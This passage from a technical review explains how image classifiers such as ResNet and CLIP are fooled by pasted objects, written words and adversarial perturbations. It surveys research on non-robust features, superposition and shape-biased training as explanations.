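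| Picture | Activity for stitching or teeth | Whale logit | Shark logit | Baseball logit | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale alone | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | Grey whale, 88% |
| Whale with small ball | 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | Great white shark, 67% |
| Whale with large ball | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | Baseball, 88% |

The small ball adds more evidence for "baseball" than for "shark", but the sea and the grey body already support "shark". The whale and the ball together provide enough evidence for the label "great white shark", though neither would produce it alone. The picture contains no shark, and the stitching is far from the whale's mouth.

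The network also appeared to use its steam-locomotive detectors to recognise a scuba diver's air tank, which is also round, shiny and metallic. It associated noodles with "wok" rather than "frying pan", although noodles don't look like part of a wok. Carter and colleagues suspect that more of the training photographs showed noodles in woks than in frying pans. Adding noodles to a frying pan lowered the original score less than the other pasted objects had.

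Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten pasted pictures on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The pictures changed the label to the intended class in about two out of five photographs. This rose to about half when the researchers chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each photograph. They also pasted in patches of random noise to check whether the pictures worked merely by covering the original object.

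The success rate is high given that people chose the pictures by hand, using ideas about the network, and didn't adjust any pixels. But the researchers selected promising class comparisons and objects. They say that not every comparison reveals a usable object, that some patterns in the atlas have less effect than others, or none, and that they tested only one network. The two-in-five figure therefore applies to selected pairs of similar classes, not to objects and photographs in general.

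### Describing a detector in words

Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected units more systematically in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. A program compared each unit's activity with pictures in which people had marked the objects, parts, colours and scenes.

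For each unit, the program marked the positions with the highest 0.5% of activity. It then searched for a description that covered the same areas, joining up to ten of the labels with "and", "or" and "not". One unit's description, for example, was "water or river, and not blue". The score for a description is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both the unit and the description cover}}{\text{area that either of them covers}}$$

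which is called intersection over union. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units and judged that 88 (69%) responded to a meaningful combination of things and the other 31% to at least some unrelated things. A single label could be misleading even for the meaningful units. The best single label for one unit was "bullring", but a longer description showed that the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another unit's labels were "cradle", "bus" and "fire escape", which seem unrelated but all have vertical rails.

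The researchers next looked for odd descriptions among the units with the largest weights for each scene, and edited photographs to exploit them:

- A unit that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room".
- A unit that supported "swimming hole" responded to water that wasn't blue. Making the water blue changed the label to "grotto".
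- Pasting a cradle into a street scene changed the label to "fire escape".

Mu and Andreas also tried other networks, including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and the blue water fooled many of them. They take this as a sign of bias in the training photographs. The igloo worked only on the ResNet-18, so its effect probably depended on that network's particular detectors.

Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of some of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the original label usually remained. Larger igloos worked in most positions, while larger cradles were less reliable. The igloo result is consistent with a detector whose output has much the same effect wherever in the image it is active. But they made these examples by hand to show that such edits are possible. They give no overall success rate, so the examples can't be compared directly with the two-in-five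 result.

The descriptions are also rough. The average score rose from 0.059 for single labels to only 0.099 for descriptions of up to ten labels. If a unit and its description cover areas of the same size, a score of 0.099 means about 18% of each area overlaps the other. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that the descriptions are also incomplete, because they cover only a unit's highest activity. Moderate activity also contributes to the logits, and other patterns may cause it.

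More importantly, the descriptions cannot include spatial relations such as "above" or "below", which Mu and Andreas left for future work. The method could describe the InceptionV1 car detector as "window or wheel", but would miss its preference for windows on top. A description that lists only parts is therefore no evidence that the unit ignores their layout. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating the descriptions as proof of what causes a network's decisions. The edited photographs are better evidence of cause, though an edit can affect many units besides the intended one.

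### Written words as features

CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, can make the same kind of mistake when an image contains writing. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of individual CLIP units, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP labelled the picture "iPod" with 95.5% confidence and gave "meerkat" 0.2%. They call this a typographic attack.

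A single written note can change how CLIP labels an image. According to the news site The Decoder, CLIP labelled an apple "iPod" when a handwritten note with that word was in the picture, and a dog "pizza" because of the word "pizza". Several dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a unit associated with finance, and CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. These tests used a version of CLIP built on a ResNet.

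OpenAI, which developed CLIP, considered the model's response to written words a peculiarity caused by training on images and text together. Networks trained on ImageNet also use writing as a feature, but more crudely. BagNet-33 counted text on a T-shirt as evidence for "book jacket", whatever the words were. CLIP's label depends on which word is written, so its detectors must respond to at least some of the letters and possibly to their arrangement within the word. CLIP still gives the word too much weight when it appears on a note beside an apple.

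The way CLIP assigns labels adds to the problem. It compares the picture with a short text for each class and picks the best match. If the only options are "apple" and "iPod", it has to pick one of them, even though neither describes an apple with a note on it.

### Why a small patch can outweigh an object

The toaster sticker that Brown and colleagues placed beside a banana was much more effective than a picture of a real toaster at getting the image classified as a toaster. A classifier that averages local evidence shows how this could happen. Suppose it has 100 positions and only two classes. The banana covers 30 positions and gives "banana" evidence of 10 at each, so the average over all 100 positions is a banana logit of 3. The added picture covers six positions.

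| Added picture | "Toaster" evidence at each of its positions | "Toaster" logit | Confidence in "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a toaster | 10 | 0.6 | 8% |
| Optimised patch | 100 | 6.0 | 95% |

The patch covers a fifth as much of the picture as the banana does, so it needs more than five times as much evidence per position for "toaster" to outscore "banana". Ordinary photographs may never produce detector outputs that high, but ReLU sets no upper limit on them. The optimisation program can fill the patch with whatever most strongly activates the detectors that count towards "toaster", and can leave out a toaster's plain metal sides.

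The patch also doesn't have to cover the banana. Softmax will give "toaster" nearly all the probability if its logit is a few points higher, even when all the evidence for "banana" remains. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a patch that works in one corner is likely to work in another. Brown and colleagues strengthened this effect by placing the patch at random positions during optimisation.

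Real networks are more complicated, since a patch can also change the output of detectors whose receptive fields extend beyond it. But the example explains why a small region can determine the predicted class without showing a whole object. The pattern only has to activate the detectors, even if it contains no recognisable toaster parts, so a successful patch may be more like the coloured dots that fooled newer networks than the stitching on a baseball.

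### From coloured balls to a traffic light

Researchers can find out what a successful patch contains by generating patches with recognisable features. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) does this with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The program adjusted the activity inside the generator, rather than the patch's pixels, until the resulting patch fooled a ResNet-50. The patch covered 56 × 56 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or one-sixteenth of its area.

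One goal was to make the network label photographs of bees as "fly". The patch made by adjusting pixels had fine, noisy patterns and no clear objects, while the generator's patches contained coloured balls. The researchers guessed that the network might classify a bee with colourful balls as a fly, and the nearest everyday object they could think of was a traffic light. In their main example, pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changed the result from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly".

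The network was already unsure about this photograph, but the traffic light still had a large effect. "Fly" could have had at most 45% before the change, and "bee" at most 3% after it. The difference between the two logits must therefore have moved by at least 3.7 points in favour of "fly":

$$\ln\frac{0.97}{0.03} - \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 3.7$$

A similar search suggested that adding something blue to a photograph of an Indian elephant would make the network label it "African elephant", and this worked too.

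Traffic lights do not seem to be a typical fly feature. When Casper and colleagues synthesised images to maximise the score for "fly", they found little in them that resembled a traffic light. The traffic-light pattern became useful only when the goal was to make the classifier label a bee as a fly, possibly because bees and flies share most of their features, so a small difference in how the pattern affects the two logits can decide the label. In that case, the pattern would be evidence for "fly" over "bee" but little evidence for "fly" over the other 998 classes.

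The published examples are heavily selected. For most of the class pairs, including bees and flies, Casper and colleagues tried only ten candidate pictures to paste in, each on 50 photographs of the original class. They showed the six photographs for which the classifier's confidence in the target class rose most, so a pasted object that worked on only one photograph in eight could fill the display. The researchers call their evaluation a proof of concept.

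For each of seven methods, the researchers collected 250 optimised patches with random target classes and tested each on 100 photographs. They kept only patches that the network did not assign to the target class when shown alone. For example, a patch aimed at "pufferfish" looked like a crane at full size, and the network classified it as one. At patch size, its crane-like details may have been less visible than its pufferfish-like colours and markings.

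The pixel-based method of Brown and colleagues was the least effective of the seven in this test. All seven methods included a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which may have hindered this one more than the others, so the ranking may not hold in other set-ups.

The generator's patches also worked when printed and photographed, though less well. Casper and colleagues made 100 patches, printed the ten that had worked best, and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a backpack and a lemon. Confidence in the target class averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Separately, they optimised two kinds of patch, 64 of each, on a group of other networks and then tested them on ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction produced an average confidence above 10% in the target class.

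### How often ordinary objects cause such errors

Pasting tests can show that a feature causes a label to change, because the researchers control what they add. Their success rates are poor estimates of how often this happens in unedited photographs, because baseballs rarely appear in photographs of whales and the researchers looked for combinations that the classifier would get wrong.

The successes appear to be unusual. In a control test, Casper and colleagues pasted ordinary pictures of randomly chosen target classes into photographs, at the same size as the optimised patches. The network's average confidence in the target class was only 0.24%. A picture of an unrelated object that shares one feature with the target should usually have even less effect at this size.

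In the successful pairs, the two classes look alike (whales and sharks, bees and flies, the two kinds of elephant), so the target class already has a fairly high logit and needs only a small addition. The gap is usually much larger for the random classes in the control. To estimate the rate of such errors in ordinary use, researchers would have to collect unedited photographs of similar classes and compare the error rates with and without the misleading feature.

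Isolated cases also occur with unedited photographs. Casper and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a mimic octopus "sea snake". The octopus can imitate a sea snake's banded pattern but not its shape, so the bands were apparently enough. However, ImageNet has no octopus class, so the network had no correct label to choose.

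## Whether invisible perturbations work through the same features

When someone pastes a baseball onto an image of a whale, people can see the baseball and guess why it resembles a shark. An adversarial perturbation usually looks like faint noise, even when amplified. If it works by a partial match, it must still make detectors for the target class's local features more active, or detectors for the original class's local features less active.

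Researchers have good evidence that many perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. They have much weaker evidence that these patterns are pieces of objects, such as bits of fur or wheel rim.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, which includes the output of any feature detector. Take two classes, with the label *y* equal to 1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature *f* is useful if

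$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

where the average runs over images *x* and their labels. In other words, *f* tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if this remains true after the worst permitted perturbation *δ* of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

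A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. For example, suppose one feature has an average *y* · *f*(*x*) of 0.8 and a perturbation can lower it by at most 0.3. The average stays at 0.5 or above, so the feature is robust. Another feature has an average of 0.6, but a perturbation can lower it by 0.9, to −0.3, so that the feature is correlated with the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern, because both kinds of feature lower the training loss.

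These definitions don't mention size, position or meaning. A detector for a patch of fur could be non-robust, and so could a detector for a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, so a perturbation that acts on non-robust features may not act on pieces of objects.

### The relabelling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain useful features by training a network on images that people would consider mislabelled:

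1. They took a training photograph, such as a dog, and chose another class as the target, such as "cat".
2. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network classify the photograph as a cat. To people, it still looked like the same dog.
3. They changed the photograph's label to "cat".
4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels.
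5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, each image had a random target class. In the other, all images of a class had the same target, so all dogs became "cats", for example. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad categories.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
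|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network was trained on perturbed images of dogs labelled "cat", yet it classified many real cats correctly. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The network could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible dogs, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also appear in real cat photographs.

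In the version with random labels, a perturbation may slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh showing that a network can gain a little accuracy from this leakage. The version with fixed labels avoids this problem. If dogs are always labeled "cat", a network that learns visible dog features will call real dogs cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. The network still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned enough from the perturbations to outweigh the misleading visible features.

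The experiment also helps explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs. The original perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these photographs, which is what they expected if the networks use similar non-robust features.

The result shows that these patterns are enough to train a fairly good classifier, but not what the patterns look like or how much an ordinary network relies on them when visible features are also available. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some perturbations work in other ways, citing examples by Nakkiran from which a new network could not learn the real classes.

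### Are the patterns fragments of objects?

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as part of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A piece like this might look meaningless on its own. Alternatively, non-robust features could respond to regularities in the dataset that are unrelated to the visible object.

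To separate these possibilities, they trained networks on relabelled photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that the networks would learn non-robust features. They then built test images intended to contain only robust features, using networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on perturbed images with the correct labels). They adjusted the pixels of a randomly chosen photograph until it produced the same upper-layer activity in such a network as another photograph, say of a frog, and labelled the result "frog". If non-robust features had no connection with robust ones, the networks trained on relabelled photographs should do no better than chance on these test images.

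The ranges below cover four strengths of adversarial training. ImageNet-9 consists of nine animal categories, with the photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Test images | Chance | Trained on random new labels | Trained on fixed new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt | 10% | 21.4–23.4% | 11.1–14.3% |
| ImageNet-9, ordinary | 11.1% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
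| ImageNet-9, rebuilt | 11.1% | 24.3–31.4% | 21.8–24.4% |

Leakage could explain some of the accuracy with random labels but not with fixed labels, where the CIFAR-10 networks were barely above chance. Springer and colleagues argue that even this result is informative, since robust features should push such a network below chance. The ImageNet-9 result is more convincing because accuracy was about twice the chance level.

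*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found that images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network still contain non-robust features, so Springer's networks may have responded to those directly. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are themselves made of many non-robust ones, which would explain the finding and agree with the fragment hypothesis. But the accuracy figures alone can't show whether the patterns were fragments of the frog or only occurred alongside it.

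The method also doesn't locate any pattern in the image. The nose and whiskers only illustrate the hypothesis, so the experiment supports a link between robust and non-robust features, but it doesn't show that the non-robust ones are small or belong to a particular part of the object.

Springer and colleagues also compared how widely different networks share their features. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust network's features. As they expected from this, perturbations made with a slightly robust network worked better on other networks, especially when aimed at a particular class. People usually find the features of robust networks easier to interpret, so the result suggests that perturbations transfer best when they use patterns with some visible meaning.

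### Averaging perturbations from many networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked directly for visible patterns. They suspected that noise hides the recognisable features in a single perturbation, and that the perturbation contains only features its network has learned. They therefore averaged 2,700 perturbations for the same photograph, made with 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of it for each network.

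The study used 200 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. The perturbations were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The averaged perturbations often showed the outline of the original object, such as a shark, with light and dark reversed, so adding the perturbation reduced the object's contrast.

People saw the averaged perturbations without the photographs and chose from the 20 classes. For perturbations made by repeated small steps along the gradient, they picked the original class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This figure excludes the highest and lowest scorer in each group of twelve. The researchers did not test people on single-network perturbations, but they had a comparison from VGG-16, which was not used to make any of the perturbations.

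| Measure | Perturbation from one network | Average over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 identifies the original class from the perturbation | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy of four test networks on perturbed photographs (81.8% before) | 63.3% | 13.2% |

Averaging cannot produce a shark's outline unless the individual perturbations share a tendency towards one. The outlines also appeared, less clearly, when the researchers averaged one perturbation per network without added noise, so the noise didn't create them. But averaging can make a shared pattern look much more important than it is. Suppose each perturbation consists of a common outline and random noise ten times as strong, independent for each network. Averaging 270 of them divides the noise by about 16 and leaves the outline unchanged, which raises the outline's share of the perturbation's total squared size from 1% to 73%.

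The outline could therefore be a minor part of the perturbation that fools any one network. Menn and colleagues reply that the averages remain highly effective. However, before testing the averages, they set every pixel change to the same size and kept only its direction, which amplified the faint common pattern to full strength. The test shows that the common pattern can fool networks at that strength, but not that it caused the original errors.

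They also applied the averaged perturbations either only inside the object's outline or only outside it. Although the objects covered less area than the background, perturbing them lowered accuracy to 32.2–37.0%, while perturbing the background lowered it to 60.6–69.0%. This shows that the object matters more than its surroundings, but that would also be true if the perturbation were shapeless noise that disrupted local features wherever it overlapped the object.

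More importantly, a perturbation that matches its target class should contain some of that class's features, and an outline of the original object is not evidence of this. Two examples did show such features. When the researchers turned a Siamese cat into a "tiger", the averaged perturbation made the fur more orange and the stripes more pronounced. When they turned a hen into a "cock", it made the crest larger and redder.

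These classes already look alike, but for very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the features tended to cancel out in the average. Menn and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, so each network's perturbation adds something different. Alternatively, these perturbations may contain no recognisable parts of a snake. The averages are consistent with both explanations, and the study reports no human recognition scores for targeted perturbations.

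### Many tiny changes that add up

The linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues comes down to simple arithmetic. Close to a given photograph, each logit is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values. If a program changes every value by *ε* in whichever direction its weight *w*ᵢ favours, one class's lead over another changes by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the program changes each value by 1/255 of the brightness range, always in the direction that reduces the lead. The lead falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9 points, which is enough to reverse many labels. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the lead typically moves by only about 0.015 points. This is why an adversarial perturbation can be far more effective than random noise of the same size.

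The calculation explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, but it takes the weights as given. If training has produced weights that favour fur, the most effective perturbation will add a faint trace of fur. If the weights instead result from accidents of one training run, the perturbation will contain nothing that another network could learn from. Local linearity is therefore compatible with the feature-detector account, and the two conflict only if someone claims that the content of the weights doesn't matter.

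### Features that are useful only for labelling

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) dispute that non-robust features are generally useful. They argue that a feature that captures something real about an image should help with other kinds of learning, not only with predicting labels.

Li and colleagues compared supervised training, which uses labels, with three methods that don't. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They built one dataset to contain robust features and another to contain non-robust ones, by matching the upper-layer activity of robust and ordinary networks. After training with each method, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's activity and divided its accuracy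 by the accuracy obtained with the original photographs.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features but only 0.307 for non-robust ones. Perturbations transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

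This counts against the fragment hypothesis, because a piece of a cat's eye should help a network fill in the rest of the eye. But the networks may have missed the faint patterns even if they were informative. Each image in the non-robust dataset began as a photograph whose class no longer matched the label, and that photograph remained the most visible thing in it. Training without labels doesn't favour a faint pattern over the photograph, so the networks may have learned to describe the photograph instead.

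The finding also doesn't contradict the relabelling experiment, which used a different kind of dataset and relied on labels throughout. A pattern can reliably predict "cat" in photographs but be of little use for reconstructing a picture.

### Interference between features

Superposition may explain the unit that responds to both cats and cars, and it could also explain some perturbations. If a layer has more features than dimensions (the numbers that describe the image at that layer), the features' directions have to overlap.

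Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe the effect with a simple formula. Let *a*ᵢ be the amount of feature *i* in the image and *v*ᵢ its direction, with length 1. The layer's activity is the sum of all the *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and the score for feature *j* is

$$s_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

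The sum on the right is interference from the other features. It disappears if all the directions are at right angles.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions but represents evidence for three classes, with "cat" in direction (1, 0), "truck" in direction (0, 1) and "ship" in direction (−0.6, 0.8). Evidence for a ship then lowers the cat score and raises the truck score. If an image contains evidence for only one class, that class still gets the highest score, so the network classifies such images correctly.

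| | Cat | Truck | Ship | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the original image | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | |
| Scores for the original image | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 | Cat |
| Evidence after the perturbation | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | |
| Scores after the perturbation | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.18 | Truck |

The perturbation adds evidence only for "ship", yet the label changes to "truck". If each class had its own dimension, the scores would equal the evidence and the label would remain "cat".

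The most efficient perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its effect on the truck's lead over the cat, which is −1 for cat, 1 for truck and 1.4 for ship. It lowers the cat evidence by about 0.10 and raises the truck evidence by 0.10 and the ship evidence by 0.14. The cat and truck scores are then equal, and any further change in this direction makes the label "truck", although the image still contains more evidence for a cat (0.90) than for a truck (0.70).

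A perturbation like this could look meaningless because it combines traces of unrelated things. It might still act on ordinary feature detectors, much as the baseball activated a detector that also responds to shark teeth. So superposition is consistent with the idea that perturbations use local features, but those features need not belong to the target class.

Stevinson and colleagues first tested the theory on small artificial networks. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, so that features did not overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no successful perturbations. With fewer dimensions, features overlapped, and perturbations found by following the gradient closely matched the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. This match is weaker evidence for the theory than the failed attempts, because the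 gradient in a linear network has to follow nearly the same formula whether or not features overlap.

They also varied which features tended to occur together in the training data. When the features were unrelated, networks trained from different random starts arranged them differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred between networks. When the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

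They then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They measured how strongly each perturbation pushed towards classes other than the original and the target, and compared this with the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional model was a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional model.

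Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar trend. Stronger weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the activity effectively used. The correlation was 0.14 with 29 effective dimensions and 0.79 with six. Superposition can therefore shape perturbations in image classifiers when their activity uses few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Their main tests cover only the directions for whole classes in the last layer, not detectors for parts.

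Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In artificial networks, increasing superposition generally made them more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

For real photographs, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness. They couldn't count the true features, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned patterns. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. A perturbation made in repeated steps also raised the average number of active patterns in the last stage from 126 to 351.

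Both results fit the theory. But easier reconstruction is only an indirect sign of superposition, and a perturbation might activate extra patterns for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition in ResNet-18 to see whether robustness changed, so they haven't shown that superposition makes an ordinary classifier vulnerable.

### Data features and blind spots

Crawford and colleagues argue that perturbations exploit at least two weaknesses. Some manipulate features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues described. Others exploit what Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, blind spots specific to one trained network.

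To estimate the share of each, they trained four more networks with the same design as the attacked network but different random starting weights. They assumed that these networks would learn much the same features of the data but have different blind spots. They measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output, then divided this by the usual difference between their outputs for real images of the two classes. A ratio near 1 means that the perturbation changed the output as much as a real change of class would, while a ratio near 0 means that it affected almost only the attacked network.

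The table shows results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. It counts a perturbation as a blind spot if the ratio is below 0.1.

| Largest change to any pixel value, out of 255 | Images still classified correctly | Successful perturbations that exploited a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest perturbations, when they worked at all, mostly exploited blind spots, while larger ones nearly always changed features that the networks shared. Even the largest change in the table is slight, so the pattern doesn't compare invisible changes with obvious ones. The cut-off of 0.1 was also a choice, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

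When the researchers repeated the relabelling experiment with ordinary perturbations, new networks reached 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after random relabelling and 33.4% after fixed relabelling. When they designed the perturbations not to affect the other four networks, as Nakkiran had done, accuracy was 11.3% and 7.8%, around the chance level of 10%. Perturbations that exploit blind spots evidently contain little that helps a network recognise the target class.

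The non-transferring perturbations were also fragile. After small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, 3.9% of them still produced the target label, compared with 95.1% of ordinary perturbations. The coloured dots that fooled OpenCLIP were similarly fragile.

Results from a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss also suggest that perturbations do not all use the same weakness. At the smallest perturbation size, the method reduced the share of blind spots from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to manipulate features of the data stayed at 0.38 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). Adversarial training raised that average to 1.61. If every perturbation used the same weakness, we would expect the two measures to change together.

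The method could misclassify some perturbations, though. If only one of the five networks had learned a real feature of the data, the method would count a perturbation using that feature as a blind spot. It would also mistake a flaw that the shared design produces in all five networks for a feature of the data.

### Where the predictions differ

These explanations make different predictions about what a perturbation contains and whether a new network could learn from it.

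| Explanation | Contents of a targeted perturbation | Could a new network learn the real classes from relabelled images? |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of objects | Pieces of the target class's parts | Yes |
| Other patterns in the data | Faint regularities that predict the class | Yes |
| Superposition | Traces of any feature that overlaps with the target | Yes, if features overlap similarly in both networks |
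| Blind spots | Nothing that predicts the class | No |
| Local linearity alone | Whatever the weights favour | Depends on the weights |

Relabelling succeeds on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, so blind spots can't be the whole explanation on those datasets. It fails on CIFAR-10 when the perturbations don't transfer, so features of the data can't be the whole explanation there either. But relabelling could succeed if the perturbations work through fragments, other patterns in the data or superposition, so its success doesn't distinguish between them.

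A better test of the fragment hypothesis would be to train BagNets, which see only small patches, on relabelled photographs. If they learned nearly as much as ordinary networks, the useful patterns would have to be local. Researchers could then find the patches that gave the most evidence and check whether the same patterns occur on recognisable parts in unaltered photographs. To test superposition, they could reduce the overlap between features in a large, accurate classifier without adversarial training, then measure its robustness. None of the studies discussed here reports either test.

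Even clear evidence that perturbations work through fragments of objects would be little help in judging whether the network also uses the arrangement of parts, since enough evidence for another class can outweigh the arrangement. Researchers could test this by comparing the smallest perturbation that changes the label of an intact object with the smallest that does so when the object's parts are scrambled. If the network gives weight to arrangement, the intact object should require a larger perturbation.

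## Training and design changes meant to make arrangement count

If adversarial images fool a classifier because it doesn't require an object's parts to be in the right places, a classifier that does require this should make fewer such errors. Researchers have tried to build such a classifier by changing the training images, the loss or the network's design. Each attempt also tests this explanation, provided the change makes the network depend on arrangement.

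These remedies have three different goals, which are easy to confuse:

- The network should keep its label when someone changes the pixels slightly.
- The network should prefer shape to texture when the two conflict, so that it labels a cat with elephant skin "cat".
- The network should withhold a label, or give it low confidence, when the object's parts are in the wrong places.

A network that identifies bicycles by counting wheel rims might resist faint perturbations, because rims stand out from their surroundings. It could also recognise a rim whatever the surface looks like, because a rim is a local shape. But it would still label a heap of wheels "bicycle", because it doesn't check how the parts are arranged.

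### Making texture unreliable

After their cue-conflict test, Geirhos and colleagues tried to reverse its result. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the original label. Two pictures of lemurs could now have completely different brushwork, so surface patterns no longer predicted the class, but the outlines mostly remained.

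A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on the stylised pictures to check whether local features were still enough for the task. The table shows top-5 accuracy.

| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on stylised pictures | Trained on stylised pictures, tested on photographs |
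|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

BagNet-33 trailed ResNet-50 by 6.5 points on photographs and by 30.1 points on stylised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that stylised pictures force a network to combine information over long distances. However, ResNet-50 may have done better by recognising whole eyes or heads that are too large to fit in a BagNet's patches, without relating them to the rest of the animal.

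After training on stylised images alone, the network ranked the correct label first for only 60.2% of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on photographs alone raised this to 76.7%, and a common measure of performance at locating objects rose from 70.7 to 75.1. However, fine-tuning on photographs may remove the preference for shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that fine-tuning a stylised network on ImageNet gave it a texture bias of 79.7%, close to that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The improvements may therefore have come from more varied training images rather than a lasting preference for shape.

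The stylised network was also more robust to most kinds of image distortion, such as noise and low contrast, but less robust to blurring. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* cites evidence that stylised training can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

### Does a preference for shape include the layout?

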